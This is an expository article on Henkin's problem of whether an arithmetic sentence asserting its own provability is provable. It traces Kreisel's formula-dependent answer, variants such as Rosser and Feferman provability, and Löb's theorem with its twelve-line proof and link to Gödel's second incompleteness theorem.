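# Henkin's problem: is a sentence that asserts its own provability provable?

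## Henkin's question and how the sentence is built

Henkin's problem, in mathematical logic, is whether a sentence of arithmetic that asserts its own provability is provable. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that a sentence asserting its own *un*provability has no proof in the system it concerns, if that system is consistent. The American logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence that amounts to "I am provable". Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on how one expresses provability in arithmetic, and in 1955 Martin Löb proved that the sentence is provable when provability is expressed in the standard way.

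The question appeared in June 1952 in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, and Löb (1955) reprinted it in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, above the proof that settled it. Henkin considered any standard formal system Σ that is adequate for elementary number theory, and a formula constructed so that it has some number q as its code and expresses that the formula with code q is provable in Σ. He asked, "Is this formula provable or independent in Σ?" An independent formula is one that the system neither proves nor refutes, so the question left out a third possibility, that the system refutes the formula. Henkin probably had a reason for leaving it out, which depends on Gödel's second theorem.

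Halbach and Visser (2014) remark in *The Henkin Sentence* that Gödel's 1931 paper already contained all the ingredients of Henkin's question. They call the question almost whimsical, and suggest that nobody asked it for 21 years partly because it belonged to no existing line of research.

### Formal systems and code numbers

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule, so that a machine could check any proposed proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every sentence in its language. A system is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, where refuting a sentence means proving its negation.

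T stands for a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. ⊢ φ means that T proves φ, which is a statement about T and not a sentence in T's own language.

The language of arithmetic has no words for formulas or proofs, so Gödel assigned every formula a code number, called its Gödel number. *Incompleteness*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, works through his scheme. The symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 5, so the formula 0=0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these codes as exponents of the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factoring 2430 recovers the formula. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so the same method can turn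 it into a single number.

The coding turns properties of formulas into properties of numbers. In this scheme, a number codes a variable exactly when it has the form 2^(12+2y), a condition that arithmetic can express. The condition is literally about powers of two, and is about variables only through the coding. The same is true of every arithmetical formula about proofs, which is literally about numbers.

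Because checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds when x is the Gödel number of a T-proof of the formula with Gödel number y. For any numbers n and m, T proves either Prf(n, m) or its negation, whichever is correct. The provability formula Prov(y) is ∃x Prf(x, y), which holds when some number x codes a proof of the formula with number y. The abbreviation □φ stands for Prov applied to the Gödel number of φ.

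So □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, while ⊢ φ is a statement about T. If φ has no proof, T can prove of each particular number that it does not code a proof of φ, but T may still be unable to prove the general statement ¬□φ. One such general statement, ¬□(0=1), expresses that T is consistent and is called Con(T).

### The substitution trick

An arithmetical formula has no word like "this" with which to refer to itself. *Incompleteness* first shows in English how to do without one. Put a predicate after its own quotation, as in "'is English' is English", and call the result the diagonalization of the predicate. Then take the predicate "has an unprovable diagonalization" and diagonalize it:

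"Has an unprovable diagonalization" has an unprovable diagonalization.

This sentence is about the diagonalization of the quoted phrase, and that diagonalization is the sentence itself.

A sentence of arithmetic can refer to a formula by the numeral for its Gödel number, much as an English sentence can refer to a phrase by quoting it. Let d(n) be the Gödel number of the formula obtained by replacing the variable x in formula number n with the numeral for n. This substitution is mechanical, so T can prove what d(n) is for each n. For any formula F(x), let E(x) be the formula "d(x) has the property F". Suppose, with invented small numbers, that E(x) has Gödel number 50 and E(50) has Gödel number 907. Then d(50) = 907, because putting 50 for x in formula number 50 gives E(50). Since E(50) states that d(50) has F, it is equivalent to F(907), where 907 is the Gödel number of E(50) itself.

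T can carry out this calculation whatever F is, so for every formula F(x) there is a sentence S such that ⊢ S ↔ F(the Gödel number of S). This is the diagonal lemma, and any such S is called a fixed point of F. Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, recommends proving the lemma once in this general form, because different choices of F then give both Gödel's sentence and Henkin's.

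### Gödel's sentence and the two incompleteness theorems

For Gödel's sentence G the property is unprovability, so ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, that proof could be checked within T, so ⊢ □G. But the equivalence would also give ⊢ ¬□G, making T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, G has no proof in T, and G is true because it is equivalent to its having no proof.

Showing that T does not refute G requires more than the consistency of T. If T is consistent and proves ¬G, then it proves □G, but it also proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of G. These theorems do not formally contradict each other, but they cannot all be true of the natural numbers. Gödel ruled out this case with an extra assumption, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that using a more complicated sentence makes the assumption unnecessary.

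With Rosser's improvement, the two theorems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* come to this:

- **First incompleteness theorem.** Every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete: some sentence of its language is independent.
- **Second incompleteness theorem.** No consistent formal system with slightly more arithmetic than that proves its own consistency. For T, this means that Con(T) is not provable.

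Carrying out the first half of the argument about G inside T gives the second theorem. This requires the provability formula to meet three derivability conditions, which go back to a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and which Löb later streamlined. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the next chapter of the same textbook, explains why PA's provability formula meets them.

- **D1: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.** A proof of φ has some Gödel number n. PA can verify that n codes a proof of φ, and so it proves that some number does.
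- **D2: ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).** Join a proof of φ→ψ to a proof of φ, add ψ as the last line, and the result is a proof of ψ. PA can reason through this operation on code numbers.
- **D3: ⊢ □φ → □□φ.** PA can formalize the argument for D1 itself. Writing this out takes about a dozen pages.

(The Stanford entry swaps the numbers of D2 and D3.) By D1, if T proves φ, then T also proves □φ. This does not make φ → □φ a theorem of T. For example, T proves G → ¬□G, so if it also proved G → □G, it would refute G.

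The proof of the second theorem starts from the equivalence for G, which gives ⊢ G → (□G → 0=1). By D1 and two uses of D2, ⊢ □G → (□□G → □(0=1)). Since D3 gives ⊢ □G → □□G, it follows that ⊢ □G → □(0=1). The contrapositive is ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G. If T proved Con(T), it would prove ¬□G and therefore G. But G has no proof, so T does not prove Con(T).

### The Henkin sentence

Applying the diagonal lemma to Prov(x), rather than to its negation, gives the Henkin sentence H, for which ⊢ H ↔ □H. In the English version, "a provable" replaces "an unprovable" in both places.

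With this small change, Gödel's argument no longer works. If T proves H, then by D1 it also proves □H, as the equivalence leads one to expect, and no contradiction follows. If T does not prove H, then no number codes a proof of H, so □H is false and so is H. A false sentence without a proof is not unusual, so again there is no immediate contradiction. H could be true and provable or false and unprovable, whereas the corresponding equivalence for G left only one possible combination of truth and provability.

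H resembles the truth-teller, the sentence "This sentence is true", and Dowek calls H "Henkin's truth-teller's proposition". The truth-teller can consistently be assumed true or assumed false, and nothing else seems to settle which it is. H differs because a proof is a finite object. A machine could list the proofs of T one after another, and H either appears at the end of one of them or never does. So there is a fact of the matter about whether H is provable, even if the equivalence alone does not reveal it.

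Truth-tellers also exist inside arithmetic, in a restricted form. No arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but some formulas define truth for sentences of limited complexity. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, point out that both 0=0 and 0=1 are fixed points of such a truth formula. We therefore cannot tell whether a sentence is provable or refutable just from knowing that it is a fixed point of such a formula.

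The second incompleteness theorem explains why Henkin's question omits a third outcome, that T refutes H. Suppose that ⊢ ¬H. By the equivalence, ⊢ ¬□H, so T proves that H has no proof in T. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system with an unprovable sentence is consistent. We can carry out this reasoning in T. First, ⊢ 0=1 → H, because anything follows from a sentence that T refutes. D1 and D2 turn this into ⊢ □(0=1) → □H, and hence ⊢ ¬□H → Con(T). T would then prove Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent. So T does not refute H, and H is either provable or independent.

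The same argument applies to every fixed point of Prov and shows that 0=1 is not one of them. Halbach and Visser think Henkin probably had this reasoning in mind in 1952. They add that the reasoning works only if the provability formula has the usual properties, such as D1 and D2.

### Three questions under one name

Logicians now use "Henkin's problem" for several questions that are not obviously the same. Halbach and Visser note that Henkin's 1952 wording does not mention self-reference, although Gödel had already described his own sentence as claiming its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a formula with Gödel number q that expresses the provability of the formula with Gödel number q. To answer, one must first decide which arithmetical formulas *express* provability, and then find such a sentence with the right number. The diagonal construction is the usual way to find one, but Henkin's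 wording does not require it.

We can also ask, without mentioning what S expresses, whether S is provable whenever ⊢ S ↔ □S, that is, whenever S is a fixed point of Prov. Every theorem of T is trivially a fixed point. For example, T proves 0=0, so by D1 it also proves □(0=0), and therefore proves that the two are equivalent. Henkin was clearly not asking about these cases. But whether *every* fixed point is provable is a substantial question, and a positive answer would also answer Henkin's, because any sentence that fits his description for a given provability formula is a fixed point of that formula.

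The most common modern version of the question is whether the sentence that "says of itself" that it is provable is provable. The Stanford entry warns that such phrases suggest too much. The diagonal lemma guarantees only that S and F(the Gödel number of S) are provably equivalent in T, not that they have the same meaning. In the trivial case, for example, 0=0 is about zero, whereas □(0=0) is about the existence of a number that codes a proof.

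Grabmayr and colleagues give a stricter test. A sentence ascribes a property to itself if it has the form F(t), where t is a term without variables and T proves that the value of t is the Gödel number of F(t) itself. The sentence 0=0 does not have the form Prov(t), so it does not ascribe provability to itself by this test. H does if the language has a symbol for the substitution function d, since H can then take the form Prov(d(e)), where e is the Gödel number of Prov(d(x)).

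The basic language of PA has no such symbol, so there H has to refer to itself through a longer description of its number, not by name. Heck (2007), in *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic*, compares sentences of this sort to one about the only sentence in bold italics on a certain page, where that sentence is itself the one in bold italics.

Under any of these readings, there is no single Henkin sentence. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, lists three choices behind such a sentence: a coding, a formula that expresses the property under that coding, and a method of making the sentence refer to itself. Different choices produce different sentences, and in 1952 there was no reason to expect them to be all provable or all independent. Halbach and Visser therefore find "a certain naiveté" in the way Henkin put the question. Kreisel's reply directly addressed the choice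 of formula.

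## Kreisel's answer and the choice of a formula for provability

Kreisel replied with a two-page paper that began by stating when a formula expresses provability. By his criterion, which Halbach and Visser quote, a formula P(x) expresses provability in T if, for every number n, T proves P(n) exactly when T proves the formula with Gödel number n.

PA's provability formula Prov meets this criterion. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ by D1. Conversely, if PA proves □φ, then □φ is true, because the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers. So some number codes a proof of φ in PA.

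If T does not prove formula number n, the criterion requires that T not prove P(n), but allows T either to refute P(n) or to leave it undecided. When P is Prov, T always leaves P(n) undecided in this case, because if T proved ¬□φ for some φ, it would also prove Con(T). Kreisel used the option of refuting P(n) to construct a Henkin sentence that T refutes.

### A provable and a refutable Henkin sentence

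Kreisel presented two formulas that meet his criterion, one with a provable Henkin sentence and one with a refutable one. His examples were fairly complicated. Henkin, who refereed the paper according to Grabmayr and colleagues, suggested simpler ones, which Kreisel mentioned in footnotes. Logicians now usually present Henkin's versions, which assume a language with a symbol for the substitution function d.

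For the provable case, apply the substitution trick to the formula "x = x or Prov(x)". This gives a term t1 whose value is the Gödel number of the sentence

t1 = t1 ∨ Prov(t1).

Let P1(x) be the formula x = t1 ∨ Prov(x). Substituting t1 for x produces the sentence above, so P1(t1) attributes P1 to its own Gödel number. T proves P1(t1) because t1 = t1 is a truth of logic. P1 also meets Kreisel's criterion, because it can differ from Prov only at the Gödel number of P1(t1), and T proves both that sentence and the claim that P1 holds of its Gödel number.

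For the refutable case, start from "x ≠ x and Prov(x)" instead. The trick gives a term t2 whose value is the Gödel number of

t2 ≠ t2 ∧ Prov(t2).

Define P2(x) as x ≠ t2 ∧ Prov(x). Then P2(t2) is the sentence just displayed, and T refutes it because t2 ≠ t2 contradicts logic. It is less obvious that P2 meets the criterion, since P2 explicitly excludes one sentence. Take any formula φ with Gödel number n. There are two cases:

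- **φ is not P2(t2).** Then n differs from the value of t2, and T proves n ≠ t2 by calculation. So T proves P2(n) exactly when it proves Prov(n), which happens exactly when it proves φ.
- **φ is P2(t2).** T refutes φ, so T does not prove φ if it is consistent. Since T proves n = t2, it also refutes P2(n), and so does not prove P2(n) either. Both sides of the criterion fail together.

P2 therefore excludes only a sentence that has no proof. The exclusion makes the sentence refutable, so P2 correctly classifies it as unprovable. Both formulas express provability by Kreisel's criterion, but the answer to Henkin's question is "provable" for P1 and "refutable" for P2. Henkin had not listed "refutable" as a possible answer.

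### Henkin's objection

Henkin reviewed Kreisel's paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1954 and did not accept that P1 and P2 express provability. He wrote that P1(a) expresses the proposition that a is provable or equal to a certain number q, and he called this "a different proposition even though it has the same extension". Two formulas have the same extension if they are true of the same numbers. For example, "x is an even prime" and "x is equal to 2" have the same extension, but someone could understand both without knowing this.

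Henkin held that the standard formula Prov is the direct way to express provability, and that Kreisel's methods gave no indication of whether the Henkin sentence for Prov is provable. Löb opened his 1955 paper with the same complaint.

Henkin also thought that a clear account of what a formula expresses would need its own axioms, perhaps like those of Alonzo Church's formal theory of sense and denotation. Halbach and Visser report that nobody produced such an account. Without one, Henkin could reject P1 and P2 only by appealing to what they mean. The derivability conditions, which Löb formulated a year later, give a mathematical reason for rejecting P2.

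### What P2 lacks

P2 meets D1, which is half of Kreisel's criterion, but it does not meet D2, the condition that lets T reason about combining proofs. To see this, write P2[φ] for P2 applied to the Gödel number of φ, and suppose that D2 did hold for P2. One instance would be:

⊢ P2[0=0 → P2(t2)] → (P2[0=0] → P2[P2(t2)]).

T proves 0=0, so by the criterion ⊢ P2[0=0]. T also proves ¬P2[P2(t2)], because t2 names P2(t2). Hence ⊢ ¬P2[0=0 → P2(t2)]. But the conditional 0=0 → P2(t2) is not the excluded sentence, so T proves that P2 and Prov agree on it. Therefore ⊢ ¬□(0=0 → P2(t2)).

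T would then prove that a particular sentence has no proof in T, and hence would prove Con(T). This is impossible, so D2 fails for P2.

The instance of D2 in this argument is true, but T cannot prove it. T refutes 0=0 → P2(t2), so if T is consistent, that conditional has no proof, and the instance is true because its antecedent is false. T can refute P2[P2(t2)] directly from the definition of P2, but it cannot prove that the closely related conditional 0=0 → P2(t2) is unprovable without proving its own consistency.

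This also explains why the argument that T cannot refute a Henkin sentence, which relied on D2, does not apply to P2(t2). The second incompleteness theorem still holds for P2. As Halbach and Visser point out, P2 agrees with Prov on the other sentences, including 0=1, so the consistency statement written with P2 is equivalent to Con(T).

### The method of self-reference also matters

Henkin objected to the formulas, but Kreisel's argument has another peculiarity, which the logician Craig Smoryński was the first to notice. Kreisel and Henkin found t2 first and then built it into P2, instead of applying the usual diagonal construction to a finished provability formula.

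Applying the usual construction to P2 gives a different term t3 and a sentence P2(t3) that is provable by Löb's theorem. P2(t2) and P2(t3) each consist of P2 applied to a term that names the whole sentence. So by the stricter test for self-reference, both sentences ascribe the same property to themselves, yet T refutes P2(t2) and proves P2(t3).

Halbach compares this to two labelled equations. Let (A) be the equation "(A) = (A)" and (B) the equation "(B) = (A)". Each seems to state of itself that it is identical with (A), but (A) is true and (B) is false. The property "identical with (A)" already mentions one of the two equations, just as P2 already contains t2.

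Kreisel had claimed that the answer depends on the formula for provability, and his example shows that it can also depend on how one obtains the self-reference. His claim about the formula is still correct, given his criterion. Halbach cites a formula due to Visser that meets the criterion and has a refutable Henkin sentence even under the usual diagonal construction. The formula is designed to exclude the sentence that the usual construction will produce from it. Lavinia Picollo found another formula for which the usual construction produces an independent sentence. So the Henkin sentence can be provable, refutable or independent, depending on the formula.

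Grabmayr and colleagues call Kreisel's refutable sentence a case of "accidental" self-reference, and try to define what separates it from the ordinary kind. They mainly require that the method of finding the self-referential term be uniform, meaning that it applies the same basic operations, such as substitution and naming, to every formula. An odd choice of coding can still reintroduce the problem, so they also restrict how the coding may assign names to expressions. Together, the two requirements exclude constructions like Kreisel's.

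They also show that coding alone can produce a refutable Henkin sentence. Suppose that every expression has an even code and that T proves ¬Prov(m) for every odd m. Choose a suitable odd m and change the code of the sentence Prov(m) to m, leaving all other codes unchanged. Prov(m) now refers to itself, and T still refutes it. Prov still meets Kreisel's criterion under the new coding, since the one sentence whose code changed is unprovable.

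### Rosser and Feferman provability

The answer also varies for formulas less artificial than P1 and P2, which exist only to settle Henkin's question. Two formulas that logicians introduced for other purposes behave differently from Prov.

The first comes from Rosser's improvement of Gödel's first theorem. A sentence φ is Rosser-provable if some number codes a proof of φ and no number up to that one codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, the second clause excludes no provable sentence, so the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. But the clause allows T to prove that any sentence it refutes is not Rosser-provable. Suppose that m codes a proof of ¬φ in T. T proves, case by case, that no number up to m codes a proof of φ. Any proof of φ would therefore have a code larger than m, which the second clause rules out.

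Because T refutes 0=1, it follows that T proves its own consistency in the Rosser sense. *Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (2018) concludes that at least one of D2 and D3 fails, because otherwise Gödel's proof of the second incompleteness theorem would apply.

*Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles* (Kurahashi 2014) examined Henkin's question for this formula. Every provable sentence is a fixed point of Rosser provability, and so is every refutable one, including 0=1. Kurahashi proved that some Rosser formulas also have independent fixed points and others do not. A Rosser formula compares the positions of proofs, so reordering the proofs can change its fixed points without changing which sentences are provable. The published paper, *Henkin sentences and local reflection principles for Rosser provability*, gives an exact condition for a sentence to be a fixed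 point of some Rosser formula. The negation of any Rosser sentence is independent and meets that condition.

David Guaspari and Robert Solovay had found a similar dependence in 1979 for sentences that assert their own Rosser *un*provability. Whether all such sentences are provably equivalent to each other depends on which version of the standard provability formula one starts from, as Visser (1989) reports in *Peano's Smart Children*.

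The other formula comes from Solomon Feferman's 1960 work on expressing statements about formal systems in arithmetic. A proof in PA counts as a Feferman proof if the axioms of PA, ordered by Gödel number, are consistent up to the largest one the proof uses. Every proof in PA qualifies because PA is consistent. PA cannot prove that every proof qualifies, but for each finite set of its axioms it can prove that the set is consistent. So whenever PA proves φ, it also proves that φ is Feferman-provable.

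PA also proves that 0=1 is not Feferman-provable, since a proof of 0=1 would show that the axioms it used were inconsistent. As Visser explains, D1 and D2 hold for Feferman provability, so by the second incompleteness theorem D3 must fail.

Visser showed that Feferman provability has infinitely many Henkin sentences, no two of which PA proves equivalent. All provable sentences are equivalent in PA, and so are all refutable ones, so infinitely many of these Henkin sentences must be independent. The proof uses a special class of sentences A for which A is Feferman-provable exactly if A is provable and, if PA is inconsistent, also true. Visser then constructs as many inequivalent sentences A in this class as desired, each equivalent to this condition on A. He left open whether the Henkin sentences that come from literal self-reference are true or false.

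### Sentences that assert their own truth

A restricted kind of truth-teller shows that a stable answer to Henkin's question would be unusual. A Σ1-sentence, such as □φ, roughly asserts that some number has a mechanically checkable property. Arithmetic can define truth for these sentences, so one can construct a Σ1-sentence that asserts its own Σ1-truth.

Halbach reports that PA refutes this sentence if one writes the truth formula in the natural way and uses a coding that gives longer expressions larger numbers. But Vann McGee observed that the formula for provability in IΣ1, a weaker system with less induction than PA, also defines Σ1-truth in PA. This is because PA proves that the true Σ1-sentences are exactly the Σ1-sentences provable in IΣ1. Applying the usual diagonal construction to McGee's formula gives a sentence that PA proves.

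The two truth formulas provably agree in PA on every Σ1-sentence, yet one truth-teller is refutable and the other is provable. Also, for some truth formulas, as for P2, the outcome depends on the method of self-reference. Halbach and Visser suspect that a robust answer to a question of this type "may be more the exception than the rule". Kreisel's "it depends" was therefore a reasonable answer to expect in 1953.

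### What it takes to express provability

Kreisel's conclusion follows only if every formula that meets his criterion expresses provability. Halbach and Visser argue that the criterion is too broad, since it admits P1, P2 and the Rosser and Feferman formulas. It is also too strict for some systems. For example, PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent is itself consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but it proves that 0=1 is provable in the system. Since it does not prove 0=1, its standard provability formula fails Kreisel's criterion.

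Löb's positive answer depended less on the definition. He needed conditions that every acceptable provability formula meets, but other formulas could meet them too. For instance, x = x meets D1 to D3, although it has nothing to do with provability. Such formulas do not weaken a theorem about all formulas that meet the conditions, whereas an unsuitable example would undermine Kreisel's argument.

A third approach, based on Feferman's work, fixes a standard description of proofs and lets only the formula that describes the axioms vary. Visser (2018), in *The Absorption Law or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb*, compares this condition with Kreisel's and Löb's, and shows by examples that the three are independent of one another. Feferman provability, for instance, meets Kreisel's condition and comes from an accurate formula for the axioms, but does not meet Löb's.

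Halbach and Visser say that logicians largely lost interest in what a formula expresses after Löb's success, because the question looked hopeless and Löb had shown that important results do not need an answer to it. But they think the question still matters philosophically. When we say that PA does not prove its own consistency, we rely on a sentence about numbers to express something about PA. They ask whether we mean this literally or are loosely describing a purely mathematical fact. They are fairly optimistic about finding an answer, because we can inspect the successful formulas and compare them with plenty of deviant ones. But nobody has yet explained why the successful formulas succeed.

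Kreisel later took almost the opposite view from his 1953 paper, holding that a formula expresses provability in a system only if the system can prove basic facts about it, such as Löb's conditions. In *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, Visser (2026) speculates that Kreisel had come to see his reply to Henkin as a methodological blunder and overcorrected, but Visser has not seen a text in which Kreisel discusses the matter directly. Kreisel also told Visser that some natural condition might yet settle the question about Rosser sentences, despite Guaspari and Solovay's result, though most specialists disagreed.

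In 1976 Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved that Q, a system too weak to prove that a + b = b + a, does not prove its own consistency. Kreisel's later view led him to object that the sentence they showed to be unprovable does not express consistency in so weak a system, although it could in PA. Visser finds this unconvincing, because the sentence is about the natural numbers in either case, and it is unclear why its meaning should change with the system in which one tries to prove it.

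## Löb's proof and the second incompleteness theorem

Martin Löb, a German mathematician at the University of Leeds, presented his answer to Henkin's question at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam. Kreisel had required only that a provability formula pick out the provable sentences, but Löb also required that the system prove certain general facts about provability.

Löb listed five conditions. He took the first four from the 1939 textbook by Hilbert and Bernays and derived the fifth himself. In the notation used here they are:

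- **I:** ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), which is D2.
- **II:** If ψ is derivable from φ, then ⊢ □φ → □ψ.
- **III:** ⊢ f(x)=0 → □(f(x)=0), where f(x) is a term for a recursive (that is, computable) function.
- **IV:** If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ, which is D1.
- **V:** ⊢ □φ → □□φ, which is D3.

Checking a proof is a computation, so □φ has the form "for some x, f(x)=0", and Löb uses this form to derive V. If a number x satisfies the equation, then by III the equation for that x is provable, and by II so is the statement that some number satisfies it. The main proof then needs only I, IV and V, so Halbach and Visser reduce the list to the three conditions D1 to D3.

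Löb's theorem states that if ⊢ □C → C, then ⊢ C. Löb proved as a corollary that Henkin's sentence is provable. In a footnote, he explained that an earlier version of the paper had dealt only with Henkin's sentence and that the referee had suggested the general formulation. Visser later asked Kreisel who the referee was. Kreisel answered that of course it must have been Henkin, and Henkin confirmed this.

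### The proof

Let C be a sentence for which ⊢ □C → C. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(x) → C gives the Löb sentence L, which reads "if this sentence is provable, then C".

Löb first observed that if T proves L, then T proves C. By D1, T also proves □L, and L together with □L gives C. He then formalized this observation in T, which gives ⊢ □L → □C. *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out the whole proof in twelve lines:

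1. ⊢ L ↔ (□L → C), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ L → (□L → C), from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(L → (□L → C)), from line 2 by D1.
4. ⊢ □L → □(□L → C), from line 3 by D2.
5. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □C), from line 4 by D2.
6. ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
7. ⊢ □L → □C, from lines 5 and 6.
8. ⊢ □C → C, **by assumption**.
9. ⊢ □L → C, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ⊢ L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. ⊢ □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. ⊢ C, from lines 9 and 11.

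The proof uses its assumption only at line 8, so lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence C. If C is 0=1, then □L → C is equivalent to ¬□L, and L is a Gödel sentence. Lines 1 to 7 then repeat the derivation of □G → □(0=1) in the proof of the second incompleteness theorem.

To answer Henkin's question, let C be H. Since ⊢ H ↔ □H, we have ⊢ □H → H, which is the theorem's assumption. Therefore ⊢ H. The proof does not use the other direction, H → □H.

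H's self-reference thus contributes only the conditional □H → H to the proof. The proof needs a second self-referential sentence, L, which here reads "if this sentence is provable, then H". This may be why the equivalence H ↔ □H alone seemed to leave open whether H is provable.

By the same argument, every fixed point of Prov is provable, however it is constructed. The answer therefore does not depend on the coding or the method of self-reference, provided that the provability formula satisfies D1 to D3.

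### Which conditionals T can prove

The converse of Löb's theorem is easy. If T proves C, then it proves □C → C, because a conditional follows from its consequent. So T proves "if C is provable, then C" for exactly the sentences C that it proves.

The philosopher Graham Priest (Inference, 2021) calls this result surprising. If the axioms of T are true of the natural numbers, then everything T proves is true, so □C → C is true for every sentence C. One might expect T to prove these conditionals even when it cannot prove C, since each means only that C is true if T proves it.

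Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 that PA does not prove a strengthened version of Ramsey's theorem, a true statement about finite sets. By Löb's theorem, PA does not even prove that *if* PA proves this statement, then the statement is true.

Part of this was already known. As Halbach and Visser recount, Gödel pointed out in 1933 that no consistent system containing arithmetic can prove □C → C for all C, because proving it for a refutable C would let the system prove its own consistency. Gödel's remark left open whether T could prove the conditional for other unprovable sentences, such as independent ones. Löb showed that T cannot prove it for any unprovable sentence.

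### A paradox with the same structure

Löb closed his paper with a paradox in ordinary language, which he included at the referee's suggestion. For any sentence A, let B be the sentence

"If this sentence is true, then so is A."

Suppose B is true. Then A is true, because B states that if B is true, then A is true. We have shown that if B is true, then A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A was arbitrary, every sentence is true.

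The American logician Haskell Curry had published a paradox of this kind in 1942, and Priest notes that some medieval logicians knew related ones. Löb observed that the argument does not use the word "not", unlike the paradox of the sentence "This sentence is not true". Logicians can therefore use it to test for inconsistency in formal systems that have no symbol for negation.

Replacing "true" with "provable" in B gives the Löb sentence, and the proof of Löb's theorem closely follows the paradox except for one step. In ordinary language we infer A from "A is true", whatever A is. In T, the corresponding argument reaches only □C, at line 7, and getting from □C to C requires the assumption at line 8. The conclusion is harmless because that assumption holds only when C is provable anyway.

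If T proved □C → C for every C, the argument of Curry's paradox could be carried out in T, and T would prove every sentence. *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses this to derive a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose that for some formula W, T proved "W holds of the Gödel number of A if and only if A" for every sentence A. Then W would meet D1 to D3, and T would prove "if W holds of the Gödel number of A, then A" for every A. By Löb's theorem, T would prove every sentence. So a consistent T has no such formula, and Curry's paradox for truth cannot arise within it.

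Priest is not satisfied with this standard account. Those who respond to Curry's paradox by restricting the principle about truth hold that some of its instances are not true. But all instances of □C → C are true, and an axiom system for arithmetic ought to capture arithmetical truths. Priest therefore considers systems that prove every instance of □C → C. Some step of Löb's proof must fail in these systems.

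Such systems exist, but they use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence, and they give up modus ponens, the inference from A and A→B to B. They prove all arithmetical truths but also some contradictions, including both G and ¬G. According to the Inference essay, nobody knows whether they prove the Henkin sentence. Löb's proof does not apply to them because it uses modus ponens.

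### Deriving each theorem from the other

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let C be 0=1. Since T refutes 0=1, the sentence Con(T), which is ¬□(0=1), is equivalent in T to □(0=1) → 0=1. If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0=1 and be inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

The reverse derivation uses T + ¬C, the system obtained by adding ¬C to the axioms of T. Suppose again that ⊢ □C → C.

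1. T proves the contrapositive ¬C → ¬□C, so T + ¬C proves ¬□C.
2. If T + ¬C is inconsistent, then T proves C, by the usual method of proof by contradiction. T can prove this fact about the two systems. So it also proves that if C has no proof in T, then T + ¬C is consistent.
3. From these two steps, T + ¬C proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬C is inconsistent. Therefore T proves C.

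*Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, on the online forum LessWrong, gives a short version of this proof that leaves step 2 implicit. The step is necessary because □C is about provability in T, but we apply the second incompleteness theorem to T + ¬C.

Logicians disagree about who first gave this argument. Koskensilta collected the conflicting attributions in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2* (2012), a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Torkel Franzén credited Kreisel, as Koskensilta had always done. George Boolos wrote that Saul Kripke was perhaps the first, and Smoryński reported that Kripke found the argument in 1967 and showed it to people at a set theory meeting in Los Angeles that year.

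Heck (2012), replying under the same title, recalled Boolos saying that Kripke had shown him the argument in a restaurant in 1966. But the post also quotes Smoryński, who once complained to Boolos that crediting Kripke "smacked more of hero-worship than scholarship". The earliest dates in these accounts favour Kripke, but they come from memory and do not rule out an earlier discovery by Kreisel.

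The easy direction, from Löb's theorem to Gödel's, is less disputed. According to Koskensilta, Boolos cited a 1965 survey by Kreisel for it, and a review of Löb's paper cited a paper by Kreisel and Levy.

### Fixed points without self-reference

Gödel's and Henkin's sentences have something in common: T proves each of them equivalent to a sentence that does not refer to itself.

For a Gödel sentence G, the proof of the second incompleteness theorem gives ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G, and therefore ⊢ Con(T) → G. Conversely, an inconsistent T would prove G, so T proves that if G has no proof, then T is consistent. Hence ⊢ G → Con(T). Every Gödel sentence is therefore equivalent to Con(T), so all Gödel sentences for the same provability formula are equivalent to one another. Every Henkin sentence is equivalent to 0=0, because T proves both.

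The Löb sentence L also has such an equivalent. Line 7 of the proof gives ⊢ □L → □C. Conversely, C implies □L → C, which is equivalent to L by line 1, so D1 and D2 give ⊢ □C → □L. □L and □C are therefore equivalent, and replacing □L with □C in line 1 gives ⊢ L ↔ (□C → C). The right-hand side is the conditional that the theorem assumes, which is why the assumption is enough to prove L.

Smoryński (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, describes the result about G as the prototype of a much more general theorem. Stating that theorem requires a version of Löb's theorem that T itself proves:

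⊢ □(□C → C) → □C.

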